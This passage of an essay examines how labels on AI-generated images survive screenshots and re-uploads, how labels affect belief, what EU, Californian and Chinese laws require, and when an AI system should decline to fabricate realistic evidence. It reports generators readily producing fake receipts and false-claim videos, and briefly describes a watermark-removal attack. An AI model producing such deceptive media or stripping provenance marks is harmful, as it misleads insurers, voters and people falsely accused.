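A caption has room for the full label, but it isn't part of the image file, so anyone who saves or screenshots the picture alone loses the caption. This is one reason news agencies don't rely on captions to make invented pictures safe.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the image. The main standard for recording where a picture came from is C2PA, named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its records, called Content Credentials, can include who produced the file, when, and with which tools and edits. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, compares them to a nutrition label.

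The image tool first writes the record. It then calculates a short code from the image data, a kind of fingerprint, adds it to the record, and signs the record with a secret digital key. A viewer's software uses a matching public key to check the signature, and recalculates the fingerprint to see whether the image has changed.

If someone deepened the dent in a signed picture without updating the record, the fingerprint would no longer match. If they deleted the record instead, the software would have nothing to check, and the picture would look like any file that never had one. Signed metadata can therefore expose a false record much better than a missing one. A valid record also doesn't confirm that the picture is accurate. It might prove that ChatGPT produced the driver's picture on a certain day, but not that a van hit her car.

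The record often disappears by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* warns that uploading, downloading or resizing a file, changing its format, or taking a screenshot can destroy it. A screenshot loses the record because it creates a new file from what is on the screen. In a *Washington Post* test reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a reporter posted a video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms. None kept the Content Credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was artificial.

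### What happens after an upload

A platform can read a file's metadata at upload and then display its own label, so it matters less if the metadata is lost afterwards. Two tests in 2026 measured how often this works.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports on more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Labelling also varied with the tool used to make the content and the device used to upload it.

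A correctly marked picture could still go unlabelled, partly because platforms check different parts of the file for a mark. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram seemed to read an older kind of photo metadata but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a later test with more tools. On 21 September they used ten popular generators to make realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them from empty accounts. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

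| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

Instagram did far better than in Indicator's test, but the improvement may be smaller than it looks because the two tests used different tools and numbers of files. The failures are hard to excuse, since 15 of the 17 original files carried a standard mark that free software could read. TikTok labelled neither the image nor the video from OpenAI's tools, although both had several such marks. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels only in the post's description, where viewers have to click once or twice to find them.

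Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts where they could, to see which marks someone reposting them would pass on. The platforms had removed most of the original marks, leaving only signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file.

Labels were rarer on real posts. Among posts about subjects such as war, floods and elections, the platforms had labelled only 33% of those the researchers identified as deepfakes. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers identified them by eye in a sample of 500 posts, so the percentage is uncertain.

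### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the image itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes changes to the picture that are too slight for people to notice, but a trained detector can recognise them. Because the watermark is in the visible picture, a screenshot can copy it, and a cropped picture may keep enough of the pattern for the detector to work. This is how AFP could find SynthID in the image of the pilot in Kuwait after it had spread online. OpenAI now adds SynthID as well as C2PA metadata to images from ChatGPT, because metadata is easy to lose.

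A determined person can still defeat a watermark. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, an attack that removes watermarks without access to the detector. UnMarker cut detection of even the most resistant watermark they tested to 43%. People can also avoid watermarks by choosing a generator that doesn't add them.

Watermarks also provide little information. To check for one, a viewer has to suspect the picture, find the right tool and upload a copy. A positive result shows that a particular company's AI made or changed the file, but not whose account it follows or which details are invented. A negative result doesn't show that the picture is real.

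The driver's plan might have no watermark. If a chat system writes the plan as SVG code, there are no pixels to watermark until someone converts it to an ordinary image. Visible text is the label most likely to last on a drawing like this.

The table summarises how each kind of label holds up.

| Label | Screenshot | Crop | Re-upload | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text inside the picture | Survives | Survives only if the text is in the part that remains | Usually survives | Easy with an image editor |
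| Caption | Lost if the screenshot shows only the picture | Not part of the file | Lost unless someone copies it | Easy |
| C2PA metadata | Lost | Often lost, unless the editing software supports C2PA | Usually lost in the 2026 test | Easy |
| SynthID | Usually survives | May survive, depending on how much remains | Survived in the 2026 test | Possible, but takes more effort |

An honest user can combine these methods, because they fail in different circumstances. Someone who accidentally crops out the text will probably leave the watermark, and a reader who never checks for watermarks can still read the text. Even together, the methods offer little protection against someone who wants to pass the picture off as a photograph.

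### How label wording affects belief

A label that stays on a picture still has to change what viewers think. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with a misleading AI-made image, either unlabelled or with one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

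Every label reduced belief, but the effects were small. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations. If beliefs followed a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was generated by AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34, which would move the same person to about the 37th percentile.

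The plain "AI-Generated" label did not significantly affect whether people said they would share the post, while "Manipulated" and "False" made them less willing. This makes sense if people share pictures for amusement, or because a picture expresses something they already think. But it also means an AI label won't do much to stop a picture from reaching people who never see the label.

"Manipulated" would be the wrong word for the driver's plan, although it worked better in the experiment. All the images in these experiments supported misleading claims, so more doubt was always better. The driver wants people to doubt the unknown details without concluding that she made up the collision.

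Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, also included true claims. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts each. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-made and human-made pictures, in equal numbers. One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-made picture. For another group, one in three pictures was labelled wrongly.

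People correctly rejected false claims with AI-made pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI-made pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seemed to treat a label about the picture as a judgment on the claim.

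The greater trust in unlabelled pictures resembles what psychologists call the implied truth effect. When fact-checkers mark some stories as false, readers may assume the unmarked ones have passed a check. If people expect platforms to label AI images, they may likewise assume that an unlabelled image is a photograph and that its caption is true. An old photograph of a flood, posted as if it showed yesterday's storm, would then be more likely to mislead them.

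Missing labels make the problem worse. People in the group with wrong labels were less likely to reject false claims with AI-made pictures than people in the group with correct labels. When platforms miss four uploads in ten, a liar's unlabelled picture may seem more credible because other people's pictures are labelled.

The reduced belief in true claims is harder to interpret. A viewer who learns that AI made a picture should believe the claim only as much as the words alone justify. The experiment had no posts without pictures, so it can't show whether the labels lowered belief to that level or below it. Only the second result would be unfair to the driver. The true claims were also unusual. The researchers had found too few suitable posts, so they wrote new captions for pictures that had originally accompanied false claims.

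### Knowing that a video is fake and still relying on it

Participants in those studies judged claims that might have been true for other reasons. A harder test is whether people can ignore a video when they know its content is fabricated.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched someone appear to confess. The first two used a face-swapped video that appeared to show an invented local official, John Carter, being secretly filmed in a bar as he admitted taking a bribe. Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A comparison group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the confession.

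In the first experiment, 175 people rated Carter's guilt from −3 to 3, where 0 meant it was impossible to say. The average was −0.40 in the comparison group and 0.87 among people who had been warned. About 53% of the warned group thought he was guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the comparison group.

Some of the warned participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 52 who agreed that the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was also 0.87, and 28 of them still relied on what Carter seemed to say.

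The second experiment, with 275 people, compared warnings. Among those who watched the fake without a warning, 86.5% relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. This fell to 62.5% after a general reminder that deepfakes exist and to 47.1% after the specific warning. In the third experiment, 223 people saw a generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing to eating a burger. The specific warning reduced the share who relied on the video from 87.5% to 56.0%.

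Warnings therefore helped considerably, but many people who accepted that a video was fake didn't discount what it showed. The general reminder made people less sure of Carter's guilt but no more likely to think the video was fake, and it had the same effect when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders because they can lead people to distrust everything.

One reasonable objection to these results is that Carter didn't exist, so participants had to work out what a fake video meant inside a made-up story. Some may have assumed that the researchers included the confession as a clue. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

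In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used a case similar to the driver's. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, participants read about a fictional hit-and-run that seriously injured a woman. Most then watched a generated video of a supposed witness who said she recognised the driver as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. Before watching, some of them read that the video was probably a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

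In both experiments, the warning reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt but didn't bring it down to the level of people who had never seen the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover also introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. Even the warning and the bad reputation together removed only about half of the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a story with a gap in it, so viewers of the hit-and-run video may keep blaming the driver it showed until someone offers a better suspect. The comparison group had read a statement from Whittaker about road safety but had no reason to suspect him, so some of the difference may come simply from hearing him accused. An innocent man whose face appeared in an AI-made video of a collision could be harmed either way.

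A fake may also affect feelings more than beliefs. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to think fabricated videos of politicians were real, but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had mostly faded within a week.

These results fit the Arizona court's view that no disclaimer could cure the error in *Horcasitas*. They also suggest that a label is a poor remedy for a detail that shouldn't be in the picture, such as an invented face for the van's driver.

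Viewers shouldn't discount everything in an honest illustration, though. They should accept the white van, which the driver remembers, and ignore the size of the rectangle. None of the experiments on warnings tested a label that separates details in this way. The nearest evidence comes from LeeYouk, in which 15 viewers rated nine posts, some with notes on what AI had changed and why. In 26 of the 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but still distrusted the picture, which may have been the right response to a realistic image of an airstrike. The study was too small, and its posts too varied, to show whether viewers had discounted the correct parts.

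### Labelling duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to label between providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Providers must mark the system's output in a machine-readable form (Article 50(2)), and deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial (Article 50(4)). Viewers must receive this information clearly, and no later than when they first see the content.

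Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with one exception. An amending law of 8 July (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duty to disclose deepfakes was not delayed, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Both dates have now passed, so old and new generators have to comply. The platform test in September took place before the later deadline, so some tools may mark their files better now.

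The Act defines a deepfake more broadly than most people do. Its definition covers realistic AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The maker doesn't have to intend deception. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the subject only has to be something that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic picture of the driver's dented door would probably qualify, even if she posted it honestly. The plan probably wouldn't, because it doesn't look like a recording.

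The driver herself may have no duty in either case. People who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity aren't deployers under the Act, although it is less clear how far this exemption protects someone who posts a deepfake publicly. A law firm that put the same picture on its website would be a deployer and would have to label it.

Platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) strongly encourage them to preserve marks but don't require it. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so but doesn't require them.

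The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives practical guidance. Signing it is voluntary, and it adds no duties to those in the Act. One section covers marking by providers, and the other covers visible labels, with an optional EU icon in three versions.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act applies mainly to developers. It covers generators with more than a million monthly users and, as LeeYouk notes, requires their providers to embed a hidden disclosure and let users choose whether to add a visible one. The hidden disclosure identifies the company, the system, the time of creation and the individual file. The law took effect on 2 August 2026. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment will also require large platforms to look for standard provenance data and show users what they find, and will bar them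 from knowingly removing it.

China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are the broadest. AI services must add both visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms must check uploads for that metadata and add their own notice, which can say that a post is only suspected of being AI-made. People who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete or forge a label. A service can supply an unlabelled file if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must keep a record for at least six months.

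| Law | Developer | Platform | User | Must anyone identify invented details? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must add machine-readable marks | No duty if it only passes content on | Must disclose deepfakes, except in purely personal use | No |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Must add a hidden disclosure and offer a visible one | Must find and show provenance data from 2027 | No duty to label | No |
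| China's labelling rules | Must add visible and hidden labels | Must check for labels and add notices | Must declare AI content when posting it | No |

All three laws are mainly about whether AI made or changed the content. This makes them practical to enforce, since a company can mark every file automatically without knowing anything about the event, but can't automatically tell which details a user remembers. However, a law firm could publish a photorealistic picture of the driver's car with a clear notice that AI made it, and viewers could still assume that the driver had described the depth of the dent.

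## When an AI system should decline and what it can offer instead

If the driver asks for a picture without a label, the insurer gets no warning that it is fabricated, so the system has to decide whether to make the picture at all. The companies behind the best-known AI systems have published rules on deception, but most of those rules concern fraud and false stories, not fake photographs of real events.

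### What the companies forbid

A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a product. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). The latest version of OpenAI's policies took effect on 20 November.

| Company | What it forbids | What it leaves room for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misleading information about people or events, content for fraud, falsified documents, and impersonation that misleads people about who made something | Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction |
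| OpenAI | Deceit, fraud, impersonation and defamation, and using someone's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Likenesses that nobody would take for the real person |
| Google | Fraud and other deceptive actions, undisclosed impersonation of the living or the dead, and some false claims about where generated content came from | Possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work |

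If the driver presented a generated picture to her insurer as a photograph, she would almost certainly break OpenAI's ban on deceit, even though the damage was real. Anthropic's and Google's policies leave a little more room for argument. She could argue to Anthropic that the picture doesn't mislead anyone about the event because a van did hit her car, though the depth of the dent would still be made up. Google's rule on the origin of content comes closest to banning false claims that something is a recording, but it covers only claims that a human alone created something, which fits a student's essay better than a photograph.

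Disclosing the use of AI isn't always enough either. The Pelkey video announced that AI had made it, so it would probably have met Google's rule on impersonating the dead, but the Arizona appeals court held that relying on it made the sentencing unfair.

Two of the companies have also published documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It mostly gives Claude, Anthropic's assistant, reasons to weigh instead of fixed rules. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise two later updates without mentioning any change on deceptive media. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents.

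### Honesty and help with deception

Askell and Carlsmith's honesty rules apply only to what Claude itself sincerely asserts, so they don't require Claude to refuse the insurance picture. When the driver asks for a picture of a dent that nobody photographed, she and Claude both know that the result isn't a photograph, so Claude hasn't lied to her. She deceives the adjuster later, and whether Claude should help her do that depends on its rules about avoiding harm.

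Under those rules, Claude should consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether the people affected have consented, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly or through someone else's choice. The driver has said what she plans to do, and the insurer hasn't agreed to be misled. But the sum may be small, and she decides whether to send the picture. Askell and Carlsmith consider it worse to do harm directly than to help someone else do it, as with a locksmith who breaks into a house compared with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. But most people who take such a class have innocent reasons, whereas the driver's request is more like asking a locksmith to open a particular door after announcing a burglary.

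OpenAI's honesty rule is broader as written. By default, its models should not mislead users, developers or third parties, and the adjuster is a third party. But a user can override this default with an explicit instruction, and asking for a fake photograph arguably is one. The deciding rule, which users can't override, is that the model should refuse to help once a user shows an intention to do something illicit, even if it would give the same help in another context. In OpenAI's example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but not for someone who wants to buy enough explosives to build it. By the same reasoning, it could draw the dented door for a novelist but refuse to draw it for the driver's claim.

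The model's own honesty matters more when it fills in forms for the user as an agent. If it uploads the generated picture to a box marked "photographs of the damage", the agent itself is claiming that the picture is a photograph. OpenAI's usage policies require human review before software automatically takes important steps in insurance and legal matters. That review may catch mistakes, but the upload would still be dishonest even if the driver approved it.

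### What the systems have produced

Published rules don't show how often the systems refuse. In 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator that could put readable text inside pictures. When Axios tested it, it produced plausible fake receipts, job offers and Bitcoin investment ads (*Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool*, 2025). Futurism's *OpenAI's New Image Generator Is Incredible for Creating Fraudulent Documents* (2025) describes a fake receipt that the investor Deedy Das posted for a lavish meal at a real San Francisco steakhouse.

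TechCrunch asked OpenAI why ChatGPT allowed fake receipts when the company's policies ban fraud. A spokesperson, Taya Christianson, replied that the "goal is to give users as much creative freedom as possible" and that fake receipts could help in "teaching people about financial literacy". OpenAI also pointed to the metadata in each image, though it is easy to lose.

Fake receipts have honest uses, such as lessons on budgeting, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* adds stage props and pictures for articles. But a budgeting lesson works just as well with an invented restaurant and the word "sample" printed across the receipt. The honest uses are a reason to let people make fake receipts, but a much weaker reason to let them make one that names a real business and would get past an expenses department.

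NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested whether AI generators will illustrate false claims. According to TechNewsWorld, it tried 20 false claims, five of them from Russian disinformation operations, on OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. Sora made videos for 80% of the 20 claims. The examples in NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* include a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and immigration officers detaining a toddler. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports that Nano Banana Pro made images for all 30 false claims tested, less than two weeks after Google released it.

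These tests are at least a year old, and newer versions of the tools may refuse more often. The tests also don't show how the tools would respond to a request like the driver's. NewsGuard used false claims, so a company could improve its score by checking requests against the news, but that check would not catch a fake photograph of a real collision. None of the tests included requests for pictures of a damaged car or a flooded kitchen, although the insurers' cases described earlier show that people can get such pictures from some tool.

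### Conditions for declining

An AI system should decline to make a picture, video or sound clip if the request or its context makes clear that the user wants someone to mistake it for a real recording and rely on it to decide a claim, a charge or a vote, or to judge someone's reputation. It should decline even if the event really happened.

A claim here means any demand for money or a right, from an insurance payment to a refund for a broken mug. A charge is any accusation that could lead to punishment, in a criminal court or a school disciplinary hearing. Fabricated footage can mislead people before a vote even when the event really happened. Suppose a candidate insulted nurses at a private dinner, and a guest who heard it wants a clip of the candidate saying those words. The guest may remember them perfectly, but voters would think the clip was a real recording. Reputation covers any person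 or organisation that viewers could identify.

Realism alone doesn't meet the test for declining. A photorealistic crash on the cover of a novel misleads nobody, and friends briefly fooled by a picture of a ruined birthday cake have no important decision to make based on it. A generated receipt does meet the test when an employer will take it for the restaurant's own record, even though it doesn't imitate a photograph.

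The conditions don't include whether the event really happened, because the system can't check that and the picture would add no evidence anyway. Anyone could also exploit an exception for true events by typing "this really happened".

OpenAI has an unusual rule for requests whose purpose is unclear. Its models should assume the best and never ask about the user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. There are good reasons for this rule, since asking can insult an honest user and a dishonest one will just lie. But it may conflict with the question suggested earlier for "a photo of the damage". Asking who the picture is for and whether they will know that AI made it could lead to a refusal.

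An AI system can usually learn what an illustration is for, without making all its help depend on the answer, by asking questions that help it choose what to make. It could draw a labelled diagram straight away, then ask who will see it and whether that style suits them. An honest user already has something useful. If the user answers that the insurer wants photographs, the system knows the purpose and can decline to make a realistic version.

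### Honest people without evidence

The most serious objection to declining is that it hurts truthful people who have no recording of what happened. Those who have already been disbelieved may take the refusal as another accusation of lying. Askell and Carlsmith warn Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, because it can keep people from getting something they need.

A fake photograph could hurt the driver too, because she would lose credibility, and perhaps the whole claim, if anyone discovered the fake.

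That doesn't answer the objection completely. Because many fakes go undetected, some honest people who would have won with a fake will lose without one, whatever else the system offers them. The tenant whose ceiling dried before anyone saw it may be one of them. The rule therefore harms some people who have done nothing wrong. It is still justified, because a rule that let honest people use fakes would let everyone else use them too, and each fake makes the next tenant's genuine photograph less convincing.

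When the system declines, it can at least avoid suggesting that the user is lying, and it can give a reason that would apply to anyone. It should also say clearly that it is declining. Askell and Carlsmith rule out quietly producing a poor picture and implying that it is the best the system can do, which would waste an honest user's time.

### People who go elsewhere

Refusals are easy to get around. The driver can open a new conversation and say the picture is for a novel, or use a generator that refuses nothing. If she will get her fake anyway, refusing can seem to protect nobody and only annoy her.

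Whether that is right depends on how many people give up and on what the refusal costs everyone else. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best single policy for all of them. The comparison can be written as a formula. Declining the realistic picture and offering something else is the better policy if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

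Here p is the share of those people who would use the picture as false evidence, H is the average harm that declining prevents per person who would do so, and C is the average loss to each of the others from getting the alternative instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake does £500 of harm and that an honest person loses £5 worth of convenience by getting a diagram instead. If nobody could get the fake elsewhere, declining would be worthwhile once p, the share of requesters who want false evidence, was above 5/505, or about 1%. If nine in ten of those people could get it elsewhere, declining would prevent only £50 of harm per fake requested, and the threshold would rise to 5/55, or about 9%. The case for declining is weaker when fakes are easy to get elsewhere, but it doesn't disappear. In the earlier example of people who asked for a dented door and said "this really happened",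 about 22% wanted false evidence, which is above both thresholds.

The result changes for people who need realism. A film-maker might lose £50 by getting a diagram. If everyone in the honest group lost that much and evasion remained at 90%, the threshold for declining would be 50%. The 22% would fall below it, but in the earlier example, the 77% who wanted false evidence among those who also asked for a phone-camera look would still be above it. A system can reasonably make a realistic image of the door when it has only a vague suspicion, and decline when several clues point the same way.

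People who state their plan openly are the easiest case, because p is then close to 1. A refusal may also help them the most. Many don't know that exaggerating a claim is fraud, and some will stop once they find out. Those who carry on have to lie to the next system, which makes them more responsible for what follows. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to stay wary for the rest of a conversation after a user has revealed a harmful purpose, even if the user then claims to have been joking.

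The formula counts only results. A company could have good reason to refuse an explicit request for false evidence even if every refused user found another tool. Similarly, a notary has reason not to witness a false signature even if another notary nearby would do it.

### A looser rule or a stricter one

The permissive alternative is to make nearly everything users request and punish misuse afterwards. OpenAI's reply about receipts comes close to this, and its Model Spec leaves scams and similar misuse mainly to safeguards outside the model, because they depend on how people use content after it is made. Such a policy respects adults' judgment and spares film-makers, teachers and claims trainers from explaining themselves. A company can also find patterns across thousands of requests that aren't visible in a single conversation. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated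 systems and human reviewers that look for misuse, with restrictions for repeat offenders and a right of appeal.

The company rarely sees how people use the images they generate. TechSpot reports that OpenAI says it monitors image generation both on and off its platform, but an insurer's private claims files are hard to monitor. Punishing misuse afterwards works better against a gang that makes hundreds of fake receipts than against a person with one dented car, who sends a single request and leaves no pattern to find.

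A stricter rule would forbid every realistic picture of a real event, whatever its purpose. The Associated Press has a similar rule for its own staff, and the experiments on labels and memory give it some support, since a picture can affect people who know it is artificial. Users would also find it hard to talk a system out of a flat ban. Askell and Carlsmith, who generally prefer judgement to rules, accept that firm rules make sense where flexibility would reward manipulation.

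But unlike a news agency, an AI system usually doesn't know whether the events it is asked to illustrate are real. Under a flat ban, a user who wrote "this happened to me" would get nothing, while someone who called the same description fiction would get the picture, so the ban would reward people for hiding the truth. It would also stop museums and documentary makers from doing careful work that their audiences understand, including projects with the safeguards of *Exhibit A-i*.

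A general rule based on the picture's use is better than either, but an AI system should give requesters less benefit of the doubt in two situations. The first is when the request is for a realistic face or voice of an identifiable person doing something shameful or criminal, because that person bears the harm and isn't there to object. The second is when the picture shows an event that police are still investigating or that voters are about to judge, because people may act on it before anyone can correct it.

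### What to offer instead

A refusal should include an offer that the user can take up immediately. The driver might receive this reply:

> I can't make a picture that your insurer would take for a photo of the damage, even though the damage was real. The garage may have photographed your car before repairing it. Shall I draft a message asking them? I can also help you write down what you remember.

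Garages often take photographs when they estimate the cost of a repair, and the driver may not have thought to ask for them. The mechanic is a better witness to the depth of the dent, which the driver can't remember, and might be willing to describe it in a signed note. An invoice listing the parts and hours of work would help too.

Camera footage is the most urgent, because many systems record over old footage within days or weeks. The AI system can list places along the van's likely route that might have cameras, such as shops, buses and houses with video doorbells. It can also draft a short message giving the street, the date and a half-hour window. The message should ask people to save the footage first and decide later whether to share it, since they may want to speak to the police before giving it to a stranger.

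If the neighbour who saw the van agrees to help, they should write their account without reading the driver's. The system can supply a few open questions, such as "What did you notice first?", but it shouldn't draft the answers. Two accounts in the same polished wording look rehearsed, even when both people are honest.

The driver needs a dated statement of her own, and the system should be just as careful not to suggest details when helping her write it. Asking how fast the van was speeding suggests that it was speeding. The system should ask what she saw and heard, keep her words, and leave "I don't know" wherever she says it. She can email the statement to the insurer the same day, which gives it a date she can't later change. A formal statement for court needs more care, since Anthropic's usage policy treats preparing legal documents for someone to sign or file as high-risk and requires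 a qualified person to review them.

A timeline is useful when the evidence is scattered. Hers might begin with a parking receipt from 18:10, a loud bang she remembers hearing at about 18:40, and a text to her sister at 18:52 that is still on her phone. Each entry should include its source. If she wrote in the text that the bang happened "an hour ago", the timeline should show the conflict, because the insurer will probably find it anyway and she may have an innocent explanation.

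Real photographs, messages and recordings should stay unaltered. Cropping, brightening or filtering a picture lets the other side challenge it, and some messaging apps shrink files and remove the date. The user should keep the original on the device that made it and draw circles or arrows only on a copy. If there are no photographs, the system can help the user explain why, which is more useful than most people expect.

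A labelled diagram can accompany any of this, to help the insurer or the judge follow her account.

### Five requests

Suppose a van really did hit a user's car, and the user asks for a photo of the dented door to upload with an insurance claim. The system should decline, because the adjuster would mistake the picture for a real photo of the damage and use it to decide whether to pay. The system also shouldn't help in another way, such as by writing a detailed prompt for another image generator. OpenAI gives a similar example of what its models should not do, in which the model refuses to help with a bomb but then gives the volume of a sphere of the same size.

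The driver's request for a street plan to show at her small-claims hearing is easy to accept. The judge will know it is a drawing of her account, and the van's owner can dispute it. The system doesn't need to find out whether she is telling the truth, because even if she had invented the collision, the plan would give her almost nothing she couldn't say aloud.

If a survivor of an attack is writing a memoir and asks for help drawing the room where it happened, the system should help warmly. Readers expect a memoir to come from the author's memory, and they will understand the drawing that way. Refusing would hurt the survivor and protect nobody. The system should leave out the attacker's face, because drawing a recognisable one would amount to accusing a particular person based on features the software partly made up. If a trial is still possible, the survivor should write down an account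 before seeing any drawing. The one absolute limit is that the system must not depict the sexual abuse of a child, whatever the purpose. If the survivor was sexually abused as a child, it can still draw the empty room or the view from the window.

The fourth user writes, "My ex left me a voicemail saying he'd burn my house down, and I deleted it. Here's his voice from a video. Make the clip again, he really made that threat." The system should first ask whether the user is safe and explain how to reach the police, because the threat may be real and recent. It should decline to make the clip, because a cloned voice would put words in the mouth of an identifiable man without his consent, and listeners could mistake it for the deleted voicemail. Even if the user remembers every word, the software would have to invent the tone. If the ex could show that the clip was fake, he could use that to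 discredit a true accusation.

The system can instead help the user recover or document the real message. Deleted voicemails are sometimes recoverable from the phone or the phone company, so the system can suggest asking soon and not resetting the phone. Call records may show that he called when the user remembers. If the user texted a friend about the message that day, the friend may still have the text. The system can also help write down the words as the user remembers them, marking any that are uncertain.

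The last user wants a video of a real shooting styled as a television news report, with shaky bystander footage and a channel's logo, "so people finally see what happened". The motive may be admirable, but the video would meet the conditions for declining. Strangers would take it for real footage and use it to judge the person who fired, and perhaps the person who died. They couldn't rely on chatbots to correct them. Full Fact found that most of the AI models it asked wrongly said an AI-generated picture of a cabin window was real. The picture illustrated an actual incident in which a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair plane. In a NewsGuard test of Sora videos, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% as AI-made and Grok 95%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*.

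For this user, the system could gather the published footage and witness accounts into a timeline with a source for each entry. It could also make a short overhead animation with plain figures, no logo and no sound, and mark any disputed positions. If witnesses disagree about whether the person who died was holding something, the animation should show a plain figure and give both accounts in the text.
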